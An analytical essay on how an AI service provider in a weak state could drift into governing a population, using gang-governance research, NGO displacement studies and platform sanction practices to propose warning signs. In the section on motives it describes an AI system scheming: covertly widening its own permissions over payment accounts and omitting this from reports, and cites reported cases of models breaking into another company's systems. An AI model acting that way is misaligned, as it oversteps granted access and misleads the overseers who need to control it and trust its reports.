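# Warning signs that an AI service provider is accumulating governing authority

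## How a supplier of services can become a ruler

Governing authority is the ability to set rules for a population and have them followed, including by people who did not choose the ruler. States usually hold it, but armed groups, gangs and trading companies have held it too, and some of them gained it by supplying services that a state did not. Researchers use the term rebel governance for the rules, courts, taxes and services that insurgents run for civilians. The gang equivalent is criminal governance, which *Conceptualizing Criminal Governance* (Lessing 2020) defines as the imposition of rules or restrictions on behaviour by a criminal organisation. Lessing estimates that tens if not hundreds of millions of people live under it.

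An AI service provider is a company, or an AI system acting with little human direction, that supplies a population with services such as health advice, payments or records. A weak state is one that cannot reliably deliver services, enforce law or collect taxes across its territory. In such a state, the provider may be the only supplier people have, and it may remain a supplier or begin to rule. Outside observers (researchers, journalists, aid agencies, civil society groups and international bodies) have no privileged access to the provider, so they would have to work out which is happening from what they can see.

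In a hypothetical case, a company runs an AI service in a remote district under a contract with the national government. At the clinics, the service decides who sees the nurse first and who goes to the hospital. It processes phone payments, including wages and market sales. It also keeps the land records, so a family's claim to a plot is an entry in the company's database. The state itself has only one district officer there, a small police post and a magistrate who visits a few times a year.

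### Authority, market power and popularity

The company in this district is plainly powerful. The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance, whatever makes that possible. He thought this definition was too broad to be of much use, since almost any quality or circumstance can put a person in that position. He therefore also defined a narrower concept, the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content.

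On this account, market power, influence and popularity do not amount to authority. The company has market power if it can double its transaction charge because no one else in the district carries payments. It has influence if mothers change what they feed their children on the triage service's advice, and it is popular if nearly everyone likes the service. Weber's own example was a large bank that forces smaller banks into a cartel. The smaller banks may be unable to resist, but the large bank does not govern them. It would begin to govern them if its managers could give them orders, expect obedience whatever the orders contained, and supervise how the orders were carried out.

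Suppose the company announces that no land sale counts unless the parties register it within thirty days, and that families who quarrel over a boundary must leave the disputed land unplanted until the system has ruled. If people comply, including those who never opened an account, the company has some governing authority.

Weber also observes that authority can begin in a formally free contract, as an employer's authority over a worker does, so users' acceptance of terms of service does not show that a provider has no authority over them. He adds that rulers often appear formally as the servants of the people they rule, so calling the product a "service" does not show this either. Finally, he notes that a relation can still be one of authority when people submit only because they have no acceptable alternative.

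According to Lessing, a gang that only extorts, whose single rule is "pay", does not govern, and a group that provides public goods without imposing rules is closer to a charity. Governance begins when imposed rules impinge on people's lives and routines. This leaves many unclear cases, because every payment service has some rules and has to enforce them. Weber likewise conceded that there are all sorts of intermediate steps between owing money and debt slavery.

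### From dependence to deference

The path from supplier to ruler starts with dependence. The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* that one party has power over another to the extent that the other depends on it for something of value. In the district, people become more dependent as other ways of getting the service disappear. The clerk who kept the paper land ledger retires and the ministry does not replace him. Traders stop keeping enough cash to give change.

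Next, the provider sets conditions for using its services, most of which will have a sensible purpose at first. The payment system needs proof of identity, the land register needs accurate boundaries, and the clinics need patients to report their symptoms honestly. But a provider that runs several services can make access to one depend on another. For example, it can require people to have a registered plot of land before they can open a payment account.

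The company then punishes breaches. Suspension from one app is a nuisance when there are others, but in the district, if the system suspends a man for a false land claim, he also loses the means to receive his wages and pay at the clinic. Even if the company designed the suspension as a fraud control, it is a heavy penalty for him, and his neighbours will notice.

Finally, others begin to defer to the provider. The district officer treats the register as final proof of ownership. Shopkeepers refuse credit to people with suspended accounts. Families bring their boundary disputes to the system because it answers the same day, while the magistrate does not come until March. This deference extends the provider's rules to people who are not its customers, and it can happen without any effort by the provider.

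Research on gangs shows how strongly people can push a service provider to govern. A resident of Medellín, Colombia, told Lessing that the police would take hours to respond to a stolen motorbike, if they came at all, whereas the gang members were "right there". The PCC, a prison gang that dominates the poor outskirts of São Paulo, first held tribunals among its own members. It extended them to other prisoners and later to the neighbourhoods outside, where they handled so many domestic disputes and squabbles between neighbours that a police detective complained these were clogging the wiretaps. When the PCC tried to restrict the tribunals to people from the criminal world, residents objected, so an organisation can evidently acquire more authority than it wants.

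A supplier of services does not inevitably become a ruler. In Medellín, hundreds of gangs enforce property rights, tax businesses and lend money, while gangs in nearby Cali take little interest in governing civilians.

Force is another major weakness in the comparison with gangs. Nicholas Barnes (2025), in *Criminalized Governance*, divides gang rule into coercion and the provision of benefits. An AI provider can supply benefits, but its power to coerce is mostly limited to withholding them. An ordinary firm's authority over its staff ultimately rests on the state, as Lessing notes, and an armed group's rests on its own weapons. The company in the district has no weapons and only a weak state behind it. Its threats work only as long as people lack a fallback, meaning another way to get the service. But gangs do not rule by force alone. Barnes argues in the book's introduction that Rio de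 Janeiro's drug gangs govern because they need residents' obedience and support to survive their rivals and the police.

A supplier can withdraw a service abruptly and from many users at once. In June 2026 the United States Department of Commerce required the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. Firms and public bodies in countries allied with the United States had no notice of the cut-off, and their contracts gave them no remedy. One of the models, Fable 5, was unavailable for about two weeks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The episode is good evidence of how exposed users of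 AI services are, but weak evidence that AI companies rule anyone, because Anthropic was obeying a government order.

A lawful provider is more secure than a gang in one respect. Residents of Rio's favelas punish gangs that govern badly by calling an anonymous police tip line. A family in the district with a grievance against the company can't punish it this way, because the company is breaking no law and holds a government contract.

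### Three versions of the motive

If the company in the district has gone some way down this path, one possibility is that its managers want power. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a leading AI company pulls so far ahead of its rivals that police and armies rely wholly on its systems, which it has trained to be loyal to its own values or its chief executive's orders. Cotra is warning about a possible future, with the United States in mind, and the scenario depends on AI sharply accelerating AI research. It is easier to picture an executive in the district noticing that control of the land register gives the company leverage over the ministry, and planning to use it.

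A company can also gain authority by drift, without anyone planning it. The company merges the three accounts because one login is cheaper to run. The ministry cuts the clerk's post because the register works. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over their societies without any coordinated power-seeking by AI systems. States and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because those systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has reason to keep them content, and clerks and soldiers can refuse an order. If AI does the work, both restraints weaken. The paper's closest existing parallel is the state that lives on oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. The argument concerns whole societies over a long period,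 and it is based on incentives, not on measurements of the effect. But the point about clerks already applies to the district, because once the ministry has no land clerk, nobody on its payroll can question an entry.

The remaining possibility is that the AI system is pursuing goals of its own. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses "scheming" for systems that covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. It describes how such a system, running inside the company that built it, could gather access and resources undetected. In the district, the system might widen its own permissions over the payment accounts and leave this out of its reports to head office.

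The remedy depends on whether the company's managers want power, the company is drifting into it, or its AI system is scheming to gain it. Managers who want power could stop but would rather not. A drifting company might change course once someone showed it what was happening. If the system is scheming, the company could sincerely deny seeking power and then find that the system did not follow its instructions.

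Yet the families in the district would see the same suspended accounts and the same unanswerable register in all three cases. The evidence that distinguishes the cases is in internal messages, training records and system logs, which outsiders do not have. Even disclosure may not settle which case applies. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment, had broken into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Much of the press said that the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski reject that description because the models had been instructed to find complex paths through a computer system and did so, and their operators had not reliably enforced any boundary. A company does not always know what its own systems have done, either. According to a commentary by Görgen (2026), *The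 AI "owners" are in and out of control*, OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had accessed websites of two US government agencies some months earlier without the company noticing.

Researchers who study gangs also struggle to establish motives, even though they can interview gang members. Some scholars hold that the PCC banned unauthorised killing out of moral revulsion at a cycle of murders among young men. The ban also gave the gang bargaining power over the state, and Lessing notes that it is often unclear whether moral concerns drive such governing or only justify it afterwards. Lessing adds that differences in gangs' moral appeals may offer clues to their sincerity. Since these are only clues, it seems wiser to look for signs of authority itself and leave the motive open.

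### Lessing's scale

With Lessing's scale, a researcher can describe how much a gang governs without first deciding why it does. The scale lists seventeen activities under five functions. Policing covers matters such as theft, violence and movement in and out of the area. The judicial function includes disputes, punishment and debts, and the fiscal function includes taxes, public goods and credit. Regulation covers legal and illegal markets, and the political function covers elections and community bodies. Each activity has a low, medium and high degree. The degrees are cumulative, so a gang at the high degree also does what the lower ones describe.

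| Activity (function) | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of silence (policing) | Weakly enforced ban on going to the police | Residents rarely go to the police and fear being seen with them | Gang expects residents to protect its members actively during police raids |
| Dispute resolution (judicial) | Only major or gang-related disputes; arbitrary process | Community disputes; two-person juries or another institutionalised process | Trials with several jurors, "legal" precedents, public norms and appeals |
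| Tax collection or extortion (fiscal) | Arbitrary and unpredictable | Regular payment schedule; fees for services | Receipts; a mutual sense of what the payer gets in exchange |

The scale measures how much a provider governs, not how much harm its governing does. The high end of the last two rows includes receipts and appeals, which people would want from anyone who taxed or judged them. A courteous, well-documented AI provider could therefore score near the top.

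The online appendix to Lessing's article warns against assuming, without research, that governing functions rise together. Some cases suggest that they need not. The Família do Norte, a powerful prison gang, has unquestioned control of a neighbourhood in Manaus, Brazil, yet residents said that it stepped in only for very serious fights or matters involving the drug trade. Gangs that earn more from drugs generally rely less on taxes. Similarly, a company funded by investors or a government contract might charge the district nothing and still decide who owns what. A group that governs little may also be able to govern more but choose not to.

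Lessing also warns against confusing missing data with evidence of absence. After interviews in Medellín revealed that gangs there commonly ran high-interest lending, Lessing asked about it in Brazil and found that it existed but was rarer. Without asking, Lessing would not have known either way. In the article's words, "A confirmed zero is different than missing data". If a researcher asks landholders across the district whether the system has ever settled a boundary quarrel and they all say no, that is a confirmed zero. If nobody has asked, the data are missing, and it would be a mistake to take that as reassurance.

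The same caution applies to whether any AI provider already governs a population. A brief search in December 2026, one query of the news and one of research papers, found no report of such a case, but it was too small to confirm that none exists. The closest news item was a column by VandeHei and Allen (2026), *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, about the leading AI companies' creation of a national structure to govern themselves. Rules that an industry makes for its own members are internal governance on Lessing's scheme, and they are little evidence of rule over outsiders. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) argues that AI companies have begun to make geopolitical decisions that normally belong to states, but a decision with geopolitical effects is not a rule that a population obeys.

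### Six proposed signs

A warning sign here means an observable change that is more likely if a provider is gaining governing authority than if it is only a successful supplier. The six signs below are a proposal that draws on research about rebel and criminal governance and about digital platforms. A limited search found no established index of such signs for AI providers.

1. Other suppliers of a service weaken or disappear because the provider has taken their users, staff or funds.
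2. The provider makes rules for people's conduct and penalises breaches with suspension, fines or the loss of other services.
3. People pay the provider a charge that they cannot avoid in practice and that is not tied to a service they chose.
4. People bring the provider their disputes with one another and abide by the result.
5. The provider cultivates local officials, through money, jobs, information or help with their work, until they are reluctant to act against it.
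6. The provider resists audit, meaning examination by someone it does not control, or makes it costly for users and governments to leave.

The signs involving rules, charges, disputes and officials fairly closely match items on Lessing's scale. Resistance to audit and exit more loosely resembles the law of silence and the control of movement. Displacement only partly resembles the forced monopolies that some Rio militias run on cooking gas and cable television. It still comes first in the list because a provider that can only withhold its services has little power over people who can get them elsewhere.

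## Displacement of state and local alternatives

Displacement, the first of the six signs, makes a provider's threats stronger. If the company in the hypothetical district suspends a trader's payment account while the market still uses cash, the trader is inconvenienced, but if cash has gone out of use, the trader loses the business.

### How alternatives disappear

Displacement often begins when users leave for a new service that is faster or cheaper. Their choice can take the old service away from people who wanted to keep it. For example, if a money agent needs forty customers a day to cover the rent and only thirty remain, the agent closes and those thirty lose the service.

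A provider that pays better than the state can also hire away the state's workers. Aid agencies can pay far more than governments do. *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2020) cites figures from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where a financial assistant earned $87 a month from the government and $583 from an American non-governmental organisation (NGO). An AI company needs fewer local staff than an aid agency, so it should hire fewer people away from the state. But the few it wants may be the hardest to replace, such as the clerk who remembers which land claims overlap or the ministry's only database engineer.

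Funding tends to move to the service people use. Just as the ministry may cut the land clerk's post, a donor may stop supporting two clinics where one seems to be enough. This saves money, but the service then depends on a single backer. *Beyond aid*, an IGC policy brief on health financing in Uganda, reports that HIV clinics there shut immediately and thousands of workers lost their jobs when the United States froze about $27.7 billion of global health funding in January 2025. The episode is evidence that the clinics depended on the United States, but not that it governed their patients, since it withdrew money without giving them orders.

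A government can restore a budget faster than it can rebuild records. Once land entries exist only in the company's database, a ministry that wants its old service back may have to survey the plots again. A contract can create a similar obstacle. *State sinks Ksh.104.8B into SHA system it neither owns nor controls* (Ndungu, 2025) reports that Kenya's Auditor-General found that a private consortium retains ownership of the digital system behind the Social Health Authority, the country's public health insurer, and all the system's intellectual property. The contract also forbids government health agencies to use any part of the system to build a competing product.

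The Kenyan government denies that it has lost control. Tongola's *Ruto denies Sh104bn SHA technology contract* reports President William Ruto as saying that the state had engaged investors who own the equipment, rather than buying the technology outright. Citizen Digital's *Health CS Duale dismisses claims Ksh.1.2B SHA funds paid to private firm* reports the health minister as saying that the public authority alone reviews and pays claims. Both statements can be true, and many governments rent software. But neither establishes how long the authority would need to resume processing claims without the consortium's system, which determines whether it has a workable fallback.

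Finally, people can lose the skill to do the work. The usual account, summarised in *Ontological deskilling*, a paper about medical expertise, is that doctors who delegate a task to a machine get less practice at it, trainees get fewer chances to make and correct mistakes, and the job shifts from doing the work to supervising it. There is little direct evidence. Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, includes one study of doctors' unassisted skill before and after they began using AI routinely. In colonoscopies without AI, their rate of finding adenomas, growths that can become bowel cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study only compared results before and after, so something other than AI may have caused the fall.

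Sánchez also describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which AI assistance raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If both results hold more widely, patients are better off while the system runs but, if it stops, worse off than they were before it was introduced. In the district, a nurse who has followed the triage system's instructions for five years might still be employed but no longer able to do triage alone.

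### Filling a gap or creating one

If a district had no triage before an AI company arrived, the company could supply every consultation without displacing anyone. To tell whether a provider has displaced local services or supplied what was missing, an outside observer needs to know what existed before it came and what would have happened without it. What would have happened is hard to estimate because providers choose where to operate, and one that prefers districts with failing clinics will seem to have caused the failures.

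Deserranno and colleagues avoided this problem because the NGO they studied entered villages chosen at random. They studied 127 villages in rural Uganda, where the government had recently recruited volunteers to visit pregnant women and families with young children. The volunteers gave health advice, check-ups and basic medicines. The government aimed for two in each village, but suitable people were scarce. When the study began, 73 villages had one volunteer and 54 had none.

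In June 2010 a large NGO began offering much the same service in 66 of the villages, which researchers had chosen at random. The NGO's health workers were part-time, like the volunteers, but they earned about $19 a month by selling products such as soap on their rounds. The researchers surveyed households just before the NGO arrived and again in December 2012.

The NGO found one worker in nearly every village it entered. In about half of the villages where the government already had a volunteer, that volunteer became the NGO's worker. The table gives the changes relative to comparable villages the NGO did not enter.

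| Situation in the village | Households receiving care from any health worker | Infant deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|
| No government volunteer before entry | Up 33.4 percentage points | Down 83.7 |
| NGO hired the government volunteer | Down 23.7 percentage points | Up 63.6 |
| NGO hired someone else alongside the volunteer | Up 7.0 percentage points (not statistically significant) | Down 39.4 |

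The NGO filled a gap in the villages in the top row and created one in those in the middle row. The evidence for the top row is stronger because the random draw supports a causal reading. The NGO did not decide at random whether to hire the volunteer, and it did so more often in smaller villages. Deserranno and colleagues adjusted for village size and other differences but still treat the comparison between the lower two rows as descriptive.

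Care got worse even though the same person went on doing nearly the same job. The researchers attribute this to the NGO paying for sales and not for health visits. Evidence from elsewhere in rural Uganda also suggests that the volunteers who applied to the NGO cared more about money than those who stayed. Other surveys imply that the NGO's workers spent about three to five hours a week on free health services, while government volunteers spent about ten. These figures come from different samples, so the comparison is rough.

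The NGO also affected schooling, which it did not provide. In villages that had no volunteer, its arrival reduced the chance that the local school had opened at all in the past week by 5.2 percentage points, from about 89%. Deserranno and colleagues suspect that the NGO had hired the teacher part-time, though they had no data on teachers. Health care in these villages clearly improved, so an observer who looked only at health care would have missed the effect on schools.

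Outside provision does not always weaken the state. The published version of the study, *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2025), attributes the difference in outcomes to the supply of skilled labour. The NGO often hires the government's worker where skilled people are scarce, but where they are more plentiful it hires someone else and adds to what the government provides.

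This finding may not carry over fully to an AI company, because unpaid volunteers are unusually easy to hire away and an AI system may replace workers without hiring them. The study also contains no indication that the NGO began to rule anyone. The NGO displaced part of a public service but remained a supplier of health care, so this sign could produce a false alarm in a case like this one.

### Measuring what is left

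The provider's share of a service, such as the percentage of clinic consultations or land registrations that go through its system, is the easiest thing to measure, though a large share may only mean that people like the product. Observers should calculate the share separately for each service, because a company that handles all of the land records and a tenth of the payments is in a different position from one that handles half of each.

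The more useful measure is the share of users who can reach a working fallback within a set distance or time. The limit depends on the service. Parents with a feverish child need another nurse within an hour or two, whereas a family can usually wait a few weeks for proof that it owns a field. Observers should set the limit before collecting data so that they cannot adjust it to suit the results.

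Checking that a fallback is "working" is the hardest part of applying the definition. A clinic on the ministry's list may have no nurse, or may charge more than most families can pay, so someone has to visit and try to use it. The fallback must also be independent of the provider. Two clinics whose software relies on the same AI model can't serve as fallbacks for each other, because both fail if the model becomes unavailable, as would have happened if they had relied on a model Anthropic suspended in June 2026.

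Suppose a hill district and a river district each have 1,000 consultations a week. In each district, an AI triage provider handles 800 of them, and nurses who do not use the system handle the other 200. The provider's market share is 80% in both districts, but the remaining figures, all invented for this example, are very different.

| Weekly figures | Hill district | River district |
|---|---|---|
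| Consultations through the provider | 800 | 800 |
| Those where the patient lives within two hours of an independent nurse | 720 (90%) | 240 (30%) |
| Extra consultations the independent nurses could take | 600 | 80 |
| Consultations lost if the provider stops serving everyone | At least 200 | At least 720 |

If the provider suspends one patient, that patient has a 90% chance of reaching another nurse in time in the hill district, but only a 30% chance in the river district. Patients in the river district therefore have much more reason to obey the provider's rules, even though the market shares are identical.

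A complete shutdown is a different threat because everyone needs the fallback at once, so the nurses' spare capacity becomes the limit. They can absorb at most 600 of the 800 consultations (75%) in the hill district and 80 (10%) in the river district. The hill district's patients are therefore fairly safe from individual punishment, but a shutdown would still be painful for its government. Observers should report figures for both individual cutoffs and complete shutdowns, since a provider might pressure a person or a ministry.

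Staffing and budget figures show whether the fallback is likely to last. The observer needs figures from before the provider entered and at intervals afterwards, preferably with figures from similar districts it did not enter. The order of events helps establish whether the provider caused any cuts. If the ministry dismissed its land clerks two years before the provider arrived, the provider did not cause the dismissals. The provider may have caused later dismissals, but so could a budget crisis.

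Counting workers can miss a decline in care, as it would have in the Ugandan villages. In those that began with a government volunteer, the NGO's entry raised the total number of health workers by about one for every two villages, yet the share of households receiving any care fell by 13.8 percentage points, or nearly a quarter. Official records would not have revealed the problem either. Local health facilities were supposed to track volunteers who resigned, but most lacked the staff, and Uganda had no national file of such workers. It would be better to ask former state employees where they work now and households what help they received. To check whether skills have declined, a clinic could have its nurses assess some patients without the AI system and compare the results with earlier ones.

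The observer should also record how many vital services a single provider holds. In the original district the company holds three: triage, payments and land records. If three unrelated companies held one each, the market shares could be the same, but a person suspended by one company would keep the other two services. The count should include only services for which few users have a fallback. The observer should check whether a suspension from one service carries over to the rest, because the count overstates the power of a company that keeps its accounts separate.

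None of these measurements has an established danger level. A falling fallback share is more worrying than a high market share, but it may have an innocent explanation, such as the old service being bad and nobody wanting to pay for it. The provider's response to the decline can help distinguish these cases. A company that only wants to remain a supplier could give the ministry regular copies of the land register in a standard format and train the ministry's clerks to use them. Refusing such a cheap arrangement without a good reason is more suspicious than the loss of the old service.

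### Authority beside a working state

A provider gains power as the alternatives to it disappear, much as gangs, in the classic explanation of criminal governance, rule where the state is absent. But this explanation is incomplete, so a healthy public service may not be good evidence that nobody else is taking over.

Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, does not fit this account well. It is prosperous and collects ample taxes, yet about 350 neighbourhood gangs, known as combos, operate there. *Gang rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a stronger state presence pushed the combos out. Lessing, whose scale of gang governance appeared earlier, is a co-author.

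The test relies on a change to the city's internal borders. In 1987 the elected council replaced six administrative areas with sixteen. Police stations and the offices that settle disputes served only their own area, so some residents now had to rely on a headquarters farther away than before. Over the next three decades the city spent heavily on security, and the number of police officers per 1,000 residents rose from 1.4 in 1983 to 3.6 in 2017. Because residents could still cross the new borders to use schools and health clinics, city blocks on either side of a border were much alike, except that some had been closer to their police station and dispute office during thirty years of state growth.

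In 2019 the researchers asked nearly 7,000 residents and businesses on 2,347 blocks how often the state and the local combo each responded to 17 common problems, including theft, street fights and unpaid debts. On a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always), the state averaged 0.41 and the combos 0.34. In 31% of the neighbourhoods, residents rated the combo more responsive than the state. The researchers then paired blocks within 300 metres of the new borders with blocks on the other side and compared the answers.

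People on blocks 400 metres closer to state headquarters (the median difference) reported 23% more gang rule. They also found the combo 17% more accessible, meaning easier to contact and faster to respond. State services seemed to improve by about 11%, though this estimate was not statistically significant. The evidence suggests that proximity to the state led the gangs to govern more instead of pushing them out.

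Blattman and colleagues explain this with a model of two forces. One is ordinary competition, in which a better state takes customers from the gang. Let G be the amount of governing that the gang supplies and S the amount that the state supplies. Residents will pay the gang a − βG − γS for each unit, so the price falls as either side supplies more. To maximize its profit, the gang cuts G by γ/(2β) for every extra unit of S.

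The other force comes from the gang's drug sales. Combo leaders told the researchers that they kept order partly to protect this income. A quiet street gives the police little reason to visit, and the leaders believed that grateful residents would not inform on them. The model therefore adds an amount π, the income that the gang would get from complete control of the block. The gang keeps only a share of π, which rises as the gang governs more and falls as the state does. With this addition, each extra unit of S changes the gang's best choice of G by

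(λπ − γ) / (2β − δπ)

Here λ is how much an extra unit of state governing raises the share of π that the gang secures with one more unit of its own. The term δ is negative if each additional unit of gang governing protects less income than the one before, which the researchers think is realistic. The denominator is then positive, so the numerator determines the fraction's sign. If drug income is small, γ is larger than λπ and the gang governs less when the state comes closer. If λ is positive and drug income is large enough, the gang governs more.

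A simple version of the model shows why λ can be positive. Suppose the gang's share of the drug income equals its share of all the governing on the block. If the gang supplies three units and the state one, the gang keeps 75%. A fourth unit would raise this to 80%, a gain of 5 percentage points. If the state increases its supply to two units, the gang's share drops to 60%, and a fourth unit would raise it to about 67%, a gain of about 7 points. The extra unit is worth more to the gang because the state is more of a threat. When the state is already well ahead, the effect reverses, which may be one reason combos seldom govern rich neighbourhoods.

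The survey results partly support this explanation. Combos responded most to state proximity on blocks near sites predicted to have profitable drug markets, and hardly at all on blocks far from them. But the leaders seem to have been wrong about gratitude, because near those sites, residents of blocks closer to the state trusted both the state and the combo less. Keeping police away is therefore the more plausible motive, though the researchers had no data on police visits to test this.

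The study has other limits. No block-level data on gangs exist from before 2019, so the researchers could not confirm that gangs were alike on both sides of the borders in 1987, though they report that combos rarely governed before the 2000s. Many of the paired blocks lie within one combo's territory, so the result may show where a gang concentrates its effort more than whether it governs at all. The finding also may not extend to the weakest states. Blattman and colleagues suggest that gang rule is most acute in "semi-strong" states, which can threaten gangs but not eliminate them. They also note that in rural civil wars, military action and better public services appear to have pushed insurgents out.

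The same researchers worked with the city on an experiment in 80 small areas with strong gangs. J-PAL's *Contesting Criminal Gang Governance in Medellin* describes how half of the areas received an official to help residents solve problems and obtain city services. Each official served about 2,000 people, compared with the usual 120,000. Gang rule did not fall, even in the neighbourhoods where the programme worked best. This result is weak evidence on whether better public services would displace gangs, because Blattman and colleagues found that on average the programme did not improve the state's performance.

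Like a gang with drug income, an AI company may have income that officials could take away. In the district, this might be a lending business built on the company's payment records. If user complaints would bring inspectors, the company has a reason to settle the complaints itself and discipline the people who cause trouble, especially when the inspectors' office is nearby. This analogy comes from gangs in one city, and a lawful company has less to fear from the state than a gang does.

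A provider could also gain authority alongside a working state without any such motive. Medellín's public offices close on holidays and outside business hours, whereas the combo is always there. Many residents like having both, and only 46% of those surveyed agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without the combo. The company's system in the district is also always available. Even if the magistrate visited every week, the clerk kept an accurate ledger and nearly every family had a working fallback, people might still leave a disputed field unplanted because the system had told them to. An observer who finds no displacement can conclude that the company's threats are weak, but people may still follow its rules.

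## Rules and sanctions imposed on users

Even a provider with no wish to govern has to enforce its terms of use. Honest customers would soon abandon a payment system that never closed fraudsters' accounts, for example. Terms of use become a warning sign when they start to regulate how people live, and when a person who breaks them loses far more than the service. A sanction here means any penalty the provider imposes for breaking its rules.

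### Platforms as rule-makers

Legal scholars have debated whether the rules of private online platforms amount to government. In *The New Governors*, Klonick (2018) used interviews and internal documents to determine how Facebook, YouTube and Twitter decided which posts to remove. The companies trained staff to apply detailed rules, which they revised under pressure from governments, journalists and outside groups. Klonick concluded that this was a system of governance that stood between the state and people who speak online.

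Klonick describes the platforms' motives fairly generously, saying they tried to match users' expectations because they wanted to keep them. But a user who disliked a decision could do little except leave or persuade a government, newspaper or campaign group to take up the matter.

Many private bodies, including universities and homeowners' associations, have rules and people to apply them. Klonick argues that platforms differ because they operate worldwide and have become essential to public speech, while those other bodies have narrower purposes. If that is right, the same rules can be trivial or oppressive depending on how much people need the service.

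Others think the comparison with states goes too far. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) summarises a 2023 paper by Coroado, who does not expect big technology companies to replace states, because companies with economic power do not necessarily seek political power, and economic power may be unable to replace it. Coroado does think rich companies may capture or ignore political institutions. Social media platforms also hold no territory and wage no wars, unlike the company-states described in Noema's *Social Media States*, such as the British East India Company.

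These objections count against the idea that a platform is a complete state, but a provider could govern without being one. Gangs in Medellín, for example, rule neighbourhoods where the city still runs the schools.

### Four tests for terms of use

Four questions help to separate ordinary terms of use from government. Like the list of signs, they are a proposal.

1. Do the rules reach conduct outside the service?
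2. Do they bind people who never agreed to them?
3. Does a penalty in one service remove access to others?
4. Does anyone independent of the provider hear appeals?

A rule against paying with a stolen phone concerns the payment service, but the company's rule that families must leave a disputed field unplanted extends beyond that service to farming.

Twitch, a live-streaming site owned by Amazon, punishes users for some serious misconduct that happens elsewhere. Marinett (2021), in *The new frontier of platform policy*, traces this rule to a line that Twitch added to its policies in 2018. In the summer of 2020, after hundreds of people described sexual harassment and assault in the gaming industry, Twitch indefinitely suspended several prominent streamers without public comment. In April 2021, Twitch's *Our Plan for Addressing Severe Off-Service Misconduct* listed offences, including deadly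 violence, terrorist recruiting and sexual assault, that the company would punish even if they happened entirely off the site. Under Twitch's *Community Guidelines*, the policy applies even if the victim does not use Twitch and the offender had no account at the time. It also bars such offenders from opening an account later.

Marinett does not oppose such policies but thinks they need stronger safeguards than ordinary moderation. A platform has its own records of what people do on it, but for conduct elsewhere it depends on evidence from others, which it has little experience weighing. The public may also take a suspension as proof of guilt.

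Twitch's rule covers conduct outside the service, but it is weak evidence of governing authority because most people Twitch bans lose only a streaming site. The rule matters much more to streamers who earn their whole living there.

An observer has to talk to non-users to find out whether rules bind people who never agreed to them. Suppose 50 families without accounts sold land last year and 35 of them registered the sale within thirty days, as the company demands, which is 70% compliance. The observer should also ask why they complied, because a family was following a rule if it registered so that its neighbours would treat the sale as valid, but not if it just wanted a tidy record.

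Under the question about penalties, the warning sign is that the man suspended for a false land claim also loses his wages and his place at the clinic. Linking the accounts may have saved the company money, but the nurse can treat his fever whether or not his land claim was honest.

The person who hears an appeal must be able to overrule the provider. Twitch employs an outside law firm to help investigate serious cases, but Twitch chose the firm and still makes the decision. A public body can be independent and still have too little power. Seattle has a law on the "deactivation" of app-based workers (the industry's term for locking them out of their accounts). Until June 2027, however, the city's Office of Labor Standards can check only whether a company followed certain procedures, not whether it had a permissible reason.

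Australia's national workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, is another outside check. *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) reports that Uber took its concerns to a state safety regulator after one of the tribunal's decisions. A company that has to complain to one public body about another is not the highest authority in its field. In the district, the magistrate could in principle do the tribunal's job, but would have to rely on the company's own database.

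### One suspension from start to finish

A sanction has six steps: detection, decision, penalty, notice, appeal and restoration. Suppose a farmer in the district plants a field that his cousin also claims, and the company suspends him.

Outsiders can see very little of how a company detects violations. Twitch relies on reports to learn about conduct off its site and promises not to monitor other websites. The company in the district may not need reports, because its payment records show that the farmer bought seed. If no one visited the field or complained, the observer has reason to suspect that the company is using one service to police another. A single case could be a coincidence, but that would be unlikely if ten families were suspended within days of buying seed.

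The decision to sanction a user is also hard to see from outside. Klonick recounts that when a live video of the aftermath of the police shooting of Philando Castile vanished from Facebook for a few hours in 2016, the company blamed a technical glitch and gave no details. Outsiders could not tell whether someone had applied a rule. Timing offers some evidence, since a suspension two seconds after a purchase probably had no human reviewer. A regulator with legal powers can find out more. *Uber hit with a nearly $1 billion fine for automatically deactivating drivers* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.9 million over automatic deactivations that breached European data law.

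The penalty is the easiest step to document, because the farmer can show which services no longer work, for how long, and any notice he received. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of Indian gig workers, describes one-line "policy violation" banners without evidence. It proposes that every notice include the policy clause, time-stamped evidence, the consequences and a button to start an appeal. Uber says it warns drivers "whenever possible" of reports that could lead to them losing access. But *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) describes a survey by the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund in which most deactivated drivers said they had no prior notice.

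An appeals process may exist but be hard to use. The Indian workers had to go through several screens to find theirs. Wallace (2026), in *USA*, reports that a drivers' group in California sued Uber in April 2026, alleging that the company provides no appeals process although state law requires one. An observer in the district could sit with the farmer while he tries to appeal, and note whether the form opens, whether he can read it and whether anyone replies.

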